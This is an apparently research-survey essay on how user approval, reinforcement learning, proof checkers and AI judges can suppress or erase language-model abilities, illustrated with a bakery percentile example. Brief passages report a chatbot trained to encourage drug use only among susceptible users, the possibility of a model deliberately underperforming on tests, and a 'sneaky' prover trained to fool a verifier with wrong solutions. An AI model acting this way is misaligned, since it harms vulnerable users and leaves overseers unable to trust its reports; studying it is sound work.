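A company might have four versions of a model, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of an ability that users can't see. Each version starts with a quarter of the traffic, so the average is 2.5 units. The company then moves traffic toward the versions that users approve of, and the shares become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.0. The Price equation gives the same result. With approval scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, mean approval is 2.5 and the covariance between approval and ability is −1.25, so the average changes by −1.25 / 2.5, or −0.5. The average would stay at 2.5 with equal shares and rise to 3.0 if the new shares were reversed.

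Applying the equation to AI versions is only an illustration, because companies retrain models as well as choosing between them. *Price's equation made clear* uses "transmission" for every change that doesn't come from shifting frequencies, which would include retraining. In the example, the version with 4 units still has all 4, but users encounter it less often.

The average fell only because versions with more of the ability tended to get less approval. Users have no direct reason to reject an ability they can't see, so the lower approval must come from something else, such as slower or more confusing answers. But an ability can be lost even when users are indifferent to it, if the company keeps only one version. If the choice had nothing to do with the ability, the expected average would stay at 2.5, but the company would still discard the version with 4 units three times out of four.

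### How an unrewarded ability can survive training

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can do more damage than a shift in traffic. Even so, training can't directly penalize an answer that the model never gives. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how this works in a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same question. The training signal for each answer is

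(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If every answer gets the same reward, every signal is 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the rewards don't change the model. Cai and colleagues worry about this because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. But if a model gives eight plain bakery answers with equal scores, training also doesn't push it away from the percentile answer. If the scores differ, training makes some of the plain answers more likely, which can leave less probability for the percentile answer.

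An ability can also survive because it uses the same parts of the network as an ability that people reward. The percentile answer requires some arithmetic, which a model also needs for coding and mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features whose removal substantially reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics. Training that damaged such features would reduce the model's reward on other questions. This overlap protects the model's ability to calculate a percentile, though the model may still stop suggesting one.

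The KL penalty also gives rare answers some protection. In the earlier example with β at 0.2, training left the percentile answer about 148 times rarer than the plain one, so someone who asked 500 times would have a 97% chance of getting it. With β at 0.1, the chance would be about 2%. The penalty may fail to protect rare answers in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a weak KL penalty when training a model on mathematics. The model did about as well on its first attempt as one trained without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts at each.

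Finally, a chatbot may still use the ability with another prompt or another group of users. GPT-5 held back advice once researchers told it to listen. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use only among susceptible users and kept giving everyone else good advice. A chatbot could also learn to give inventory planners the percentile answer and bakers the plain one.

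### Asking for a range of answers

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for a suppressed ability. Zhang and colleagues, who studied typicality bias, asked models for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single answer. They reason that a narrowed model responds to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but responds to a request for a range of jokes with a typical range, which is closer to what it learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its numbers closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. When they asked only for a state, it mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

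After preference training, Tülu 3 70B retained 23.8% of its base model's variety in poems when the researchers asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% when they asked for several at once, each with a probability. More than half of the variety that seemed lost was therefore still available. But the measure only captures how much the poems differ in meaning, so it doesn't show that the model could still write the particular poems its base model would have written.

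People also noticed the added variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. Most of the increase for jokes therefore came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

This kind of prompt helps because the user doesn't have to know what is missing. The bakery owner could ask for five ways to decide how many loaves to bake, including unusual ones, and might see the percentile rule among them. But the owner would still have to pick the best of the five, which brings back the recognition gap.

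### Sampling a base model differently

Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by changing how they draw answers from a model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used a method they call power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, making likely answers much more likely. The usual way to make a model less random, lowering its "temperature", sharpens the choice of each next word separately.

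Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. It starts with step B the other 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, so each of those solutions has a probability of 30%. Sharpening only the first-step probabilities, by raising them to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, makes the model choose B 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions in the same way makes it choose A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely solution.

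Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new text according to the probabilities of both versions. It repeats this as the answer grows, using about nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once. The table compares the results with those of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

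| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Phi-3.5-mini solved 21% of the programming problems under ordinary sampling and 73% under power sampling. Power sampling uses no training, answer key or examples, so the model must already have been able to solve the problems it solved this way. Its score under ordinary sampling therefore badly understated its ability.

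The method works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Overall, it did no better than always choosing the most likely next token, partly because the sampler more often got stuck repeating text or ran out of space before giving an answer. Even on the easier mathematics test, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models. Karan and Du recovered 87% with a Qwen model, but they measured the gain against ordinary sampling, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured it against sampling at a lower temperature, which already improves results.

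Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would help the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with this word raised its score to 13.2%, a gain about a third as large as the one from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so the extra solutions must have come from the base model.

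In another test, the base model wrote the solution, but the researchers inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. They replaced only about 4% of the tokens, and the score rose to 18.4%. It is harder to tell from this test whether the base model already had the ability, because someone allowed to change 1 word in 25 can supply a lot of knowledge. For example, an inventory planner could probably turn the plain bakery answer into the percentile answer within that limit.

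### The dispute over repeated attempts

A model that rarely solves a problem may still be able to solve it, so researchers often measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

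Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it had rarely answered correctly, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

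Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent but taught no new kinds of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

These results suggest that base models have many abilities they don't show by default. But training can apparently remove some abilities too, because the trained models failed, even after many attempts, on problems the base models could solve. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. The trained models fell short even though they were always rewarded for correct answers. People can rate a worse answer higher, so training on human approval might remove more abilities.

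The replies mostly dispute the claim that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that training encourages correct reasoning. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), other researchers found that long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model.

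Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. They attribute this loss to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more practice can't improve that score but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

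Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. On difficult tests, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than its base model did. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' point that a model learns nothing from a group of failures. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues' reward gives each wrong answer −1 without subtracting the group's average, so eight failures still push the model toward other answers. A rare good answer can then become more likely when training penalizes common bad ones.

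Cai and colleagues overcame the failures by showing models a stronger model's solutions. In each of three rounds, the models saw solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. On average, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

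*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. But both sides accept that such training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when allowed many attempts. They disagree about whether this reduction hides new abilities and whether better training can avoid it.

A model that no longer solves a problem within a set number of attempts may still be able to solve it. If training cuts the model's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' method, which combines the base and trained models, also shows that the trained model's choices can be used without reducing variety. Each model alone solved about 61% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, while the combination solved 67.5%.

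### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Studies of the inside of a network also suggest that much of an apparently lost ability can remain. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks designed so that the researchers would know which abilities each model had. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over the old ability and left the ability in place. A little further training on a task that needed the ability brought it back.

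Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that a model first infers the task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. If so, a prompt unlike that data should bring back the old behavior. When they translated prompts into other languages, they recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to remove.

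*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers often leaves a language model so close to its starting point that a linear approximation predicts its behavior well. The model's internal representations hardly change. This training is therefore unlikely to erase abilities wholesale, but a small change in the weights can still make a particular answer very rare.

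### Abilities that training damages

Longer training can do more harm, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They first trained it on an uneven mix of digits, in which the most common made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest under 3%. They then used reinforcement learning to train it mainly on the rare digits. At first the network recognized more digits when given several attempts, but as training continued it got steadily worse at the common ones, and its overall score fell.

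They think this helps explain the conflicting results about reasoning. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, a model has little to forget, so its gains are visible. On familiar mathematics, it can improve on hard problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. An unrewarded ability is therefore at risk when developers train a model hard on something else, whatever users think of that ability.

Phi-3.5-mini may be an example. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely improved its mathematics, but its programming score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can have similar side effects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that RLHF made models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and that mixing pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these losses.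 The effect of RLHF also depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which it made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

Models can also lose calibration, the match between their confidence and their accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. In slides for a conference talk, Karan and Du describe models trained this way as "generally uncalibrated and overconfident". Users could easily overlook the loss, because they can't tell from a single answer whether 70% was the right confidence.

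Some lost calibration may be easy to restore. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and training has the same effect as raising both to the fourth power and rescaling. The probabilities become 97% and 3%, but the first answer is still right only 70% of the time. Taking the fourth root and rescaling would restore the original probabilities. But if training sharpened some answers more than others, no single correction would work for all of them.

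Distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, can produce a model that lacks an ability the original only suppressed. It can also add abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But distillation passes on only what appears in the stronger model's answers. If the stronger model gives the percentile answer 1 time in 1,000, a set of 500 answers to such questions has a 61% chance of containing no example. If it gave that answer 1 time in 100, the chance would be under 1%. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research in which repeated training on model-generated text removed rare cases from the original range. The percentile rule may still have appeared in the smaller model's own pretraining data, but the model can't learn it from answers that never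 include it.

When a company retires a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, users also lose access to the model's abilities, even if the company keeps the weights.

### Telling a suppressed ability from an erased one

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities even before selection. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, found that scores on reasoning tests depended heavily on the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt. Longer examples generally helped on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long the model reasoned, so the developers left them out and sampled many answers instead. Researchers who use a poor prompt before selection may conclude that the model never had an ability, and so miss its later loss.

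If the selected model succeeds at a task, that shows the ability wasn't erased only if the success wasn't a lucky guess and the prompt didn't give the answer away. For example, asking a chatbot to bake enough loaves for the 80th percentile of demand tests whether it can do the calculation, but not whether it can find the rule. To test that, the prompt could ask how to balance unsold loaves against missed sales.

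If the selected model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The prompt may also be lowering the model's performance. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced their base model to write "Wait" at fixed points to imitate the trained model, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, even though its weights were unchanged. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which would make an intact ability look lost.

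If prompts and sampling fail, researchers can try light training. For the bakery, they could train the selected model on 50 examples of the percentile rule for newspapers and flowers, then test it on hospital beds, and do the same with a similar model that had never learned the rule. If the selected model needed 50 examples and the other needed 5,000, most of the ability was still there, but if both needed 5,000, it was effectively erased.

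The comparison model is hard to build. Almost any large body of text mentions the percentile rule, so researchers would have to remove those passages and pretrain a new model. Without such a model, they can show that an ability is easy to teach but not that the selected model had kept it.

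## Selection by proof checkers, outcomes and AI judges

Developers wouldn't need to restore an ability if training had rewarded it all along, whether or not anyone recognized it. Verifiable rewards can reinforce such an ability when a program can check the answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program tests each one, for instance by running the code in it. Answers that pass get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

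The common training method that compares answers within a group reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare. Suppose that one answer in a group of eight passes, and that passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the passing answer gets a signal of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If four of the eight pass, each passing answer gets a signal of only 1. By contrast, raters who prefer familiar answers make rare answers less common.

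Selection by automatic checks can favor a correct answer even if nobody understands how the AI reached it. A software test compares a program's output with the expected output, so an unusual method that works scores as well as a standard one. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning games, so it could learn to play move 37 without the commentators' approval. After a model is on sale, buyers can also judge it by measured outcomes, as when a software company counts the faults in code the model wrote.

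But a check may also pass wrong answers, and this does the most damage when correct answers are rare. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 95% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, about 17% of those that pass are correct, so most of the programs that training rewards are wrong.

Proof checkers hardly ever accept a wrong answer. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. People still have to check that the theorem's formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

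### Proofs from unreleased models

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof that it can, and a version in Lean.

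About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased AI model found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that this model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 49 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 physics calculations. So the ability existed before any customer could pay for it. But the proof doesn't show that verifiable rewards gave the model this ability, because Lean can confirm a proof regardless of how the model was trained.

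People also chose which problems the agents worked on. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the company heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been resolved and set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If a model can prove something important that nobody has thought to ask about, a proof checker won't reveal that ability.

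Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, making heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster's statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said the model didn't look up user data, but it didn't say whether the model had trained on the sessions. If the model had learned the approach from experts, its proof would be weaker evidence of an ability that people hadn't recognized.

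### True but not understood

Many mathematicians think that proofs are the wrong thing to select for. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists worry that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas, and that these ideas will never fully develop unless mathematicians take them up.

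The declaration points to a weakness of verifiable rewards. Lean accepts both a proof that introduces a powerful new idea and one that works through thousands of cases, so a reward based on Lean alone would score them equally. Training on such a reward doesn't favor the proof that people could learn from. A model might be able to explain its ideas well but never do so, just as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks might never mention the percentile rule.

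A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. If Lean has confirmed theorem A and a mathematician proves that A implies B, the mathematician knows that B is true without having read the proof of A. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, he notes, and the human classification of finite simple groups already runs to more pages than any one person can absorb.

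Proofs and Prompts published a reply by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, alongside Nguyen's. Doğan agrees with the medalists that understanding matters more than results, but says universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. If so, human institutions were already selecting for results as a proxy for understanding before AI companies did, though more slowly.

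Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But he says mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers, who also won the Fields Medal, doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him when he later studied the subject.

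### What programs and written criteria miss

On a website where people ask mathematics questions, checking whether an answer is correct does little to predict whether the asker will accept it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this using AUC, the chance that a model scores a text people chose above one they didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Programs that checked correctness reached at most 0.55, while criteria in plain words, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, reached about 0.65. Askers may still care about correctness, because if most answers on the site are correct, correctness can't explain why they accept one over another.

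The mathematics website is one part of a much larger study, which covers 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. Spangher and colleagues used choices that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted and which jokes Reddit users upvoted.

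They then predicted these choices in three ways. The first used only programs, which can count words or run tests. The second added criteria in plain language, which an AI judge applied to each text. The third, the full model, was a language model trained on the texts and the choices themselves, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had put into words. The share of predictable preference that people can state is

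(AUC with stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the stated criteria account for 57% of the full model's performance (0.165/0.292). Some of the remaining 43% may come from misleading cues, since the full model's score fell toward 0.73 as the researchers corrected for more features unrelated to a story's quality. At 0.73, the stated criteria would account for 72%, leaving 28% unexplained.

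Stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, the criteria missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs alone accounted for between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in Reddit's votes on jokes, although programs could check little of it.

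In general, the stated criteria also missed more when more people took part in a choice. They captured everything the full model could predict about which stories experts choose for lists of the best, 64% of what it could predict about which papers win prizes, and 58% of what it could predict about how often other researchers cite a paper.

To find what the criteria had missed, two annotators compared texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria with texts whose two scores were closer. They often found clear writing or a twist, and in about a sixth of the texts they found novelty. This is some evidence that people's choices don't always favor the familiar. A developer who replaced people's votes with a rubric might have lost the novelty they rewarded in these texts.

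When the full model and the stated criteria disagreed about which of several texts people had chosen, the full model was usually right. It was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria for citations and 1.4 times as often for accepted answers in mathematics.

Spangher and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer selects AI-written text by stated criteria. For each prompt, they collected 18 AI answers and some human ones, then ranked them by the stated criteria and with the full model. On average, the full model's top answer ranked at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the criteria's top answer ranked at only about the 60th percentile with the full model. Selecting by stated criteria therefore sacrifices more of the unstated preference than selecting with the full model sacrifices on the criteria. In one case, the criteria favored a scene full of dialogue and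 rising tension, while the full model favored a first-person account with a distinctive voice. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

The loss is modest, since a text picked at random would rank at about the 50th percentile. People did not judge these particular texts, so the full model may be wrong about them. The researchers also left training on the criteria for later work, and it could increase the loss because it searches through far more answers than a choice among about 20.

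The study can't detect quality that people don't prefer, because it uses human preference as its standard. The full model learned from people's choices. If everyone votes against the percentile answer, the model will predict that the answer loses, and the researchers will count that prediction as a success. A reward based on the full model would preserve tastes that people can't explain, but also any mistakes they share.

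### AI models as judges

An AI judge could do better than users if it knows more than they do. A model that learned inventory planning in pretraining could recognize the percentile answer even though the bakery owner can't. But if post-training makes a model write more predictable text, it might also make the model prefer such text when judging. Developers who relied on that judge would reinforce the narrowing.

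*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At every stage of training, each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. It also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by the probability another model gave to each next token.

The writing became more predictable, as expected. Measured with the other family's base model, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token after training, and Zephyr's were about 24% less surprising. But when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the judges which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on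 pairs that differed a lot.

A 5-point bias could still matter if a developer trained a model on the judge's choices. Suppose the judge picks the more predictable of two equally good stories 55% of the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, RLHF would make the predictable story about 7 times as common as the other.

Judges may also favor predictable text before post-training starts, since OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that AI judges give easily predicted text higher scores than people do, and Tutone and colleagues (2026), who found that a judge preferred the typical style of AI writing to the unpredictability of human stories.

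The researchers also paired stories with copies whose words were in random order and asked the judges which was more creative. Both base models chose the real story about 90% of the time. Every trained judge failed this test, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The same trained judges passed when asked which text was better. The Zephyr model may have treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. A developer who tells an AI judge to reward creativity in order to protect unfamiliar answers could end up rewarding nonsense.

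A bias toward predictable text is also hard to distinguish from good judgment. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. When they increased the randomness of the writing, some stories contradicted themselves. One treated a river's absence from a map as strange, even though the river hadn't existed for centuries. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable story in six, so an AI judge with the same preference might well be right.

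In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) report a bias in the opposite direction, a "novelty bias" that leads AI judges to treat new or unusual information as more accurate. To test for a bias, they had a large model rewrite wrong answers to include its suspected source, then checked whether an AI judge made more mistakes. Across seven small judges, all the biases they found raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. But they counted a bias as real if the error rate rose at all, so some of the dozens they list may be due to chance. They also used their method to build a harder test, on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.

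Judges that react to the wrong features need a different remedy from judges that don't know enough. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem bias and the second error. For example, someone might write, "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there," meaning that the awkwardness remained. A judge that knows the phrase "break the ice" may prefer an answer saying that the person made an effort to be sociable. Zhou and colleagues classify this as an error because the judge has misunderstood the sentence.

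One list of 12 biases in AI judges includes preferences for long answers, citations and a confident tone. The last two also misled people in the experiments with physicians and crowdworkers, so replacing users with AI judges won't necessarily remove users' mistakes. Training judges on examples of these biases reduced the biases with little loss of general accuracy. This training wouldn't teach a judge the percentile rule if the judge didn't already know it.

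### Making good answers easier to recognize

Developers can train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check, instead of finding a better judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In the "sneaky" role, they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

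Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking them.

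The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct, so training for legibility can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model knows two methods. The first gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. The second is right 95% of the time but is harder to follow, so the verifier accepts only 60% of its correct solutions. The first method earns a reward 72% of the time and the second 57%, so training favors the less accurate method. Legibility training could therefore suppress an unfamiliar ability, just as human approval does.

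Developers can also give human judges critiques written by AI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticize code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a rater. People working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than it did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

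Critiques correct only part of the recognition gap. They can lower the score of an answer that looks better than it is, but they don't raise the score of one that looks worse than it is, like the percentile answer. A critic asked to find problems with that answer might correctly point out that baking 117 loaves leaves more bread unsold on most days. An AI assistant would have to argue for the answer as well as against it to help here, and the rater would need a way to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

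One way to keep legibility from reducing performance is to let one model find the answer and another make it easy to check. OpenAI divided its work on the Navier–Stokes problem this way. Its strongest agents found the proof without having to write it in Lean. In the account that Willison quotes, GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. A chatbot could do something similar for the bakery, using one model to work out that the owner should bake 117 loaves and another to explain why. The explanation could be that a shop baking 100 runs out on about half of all days, and that each missed sale costs $4 in profit while each unsold loaf costs only $1.
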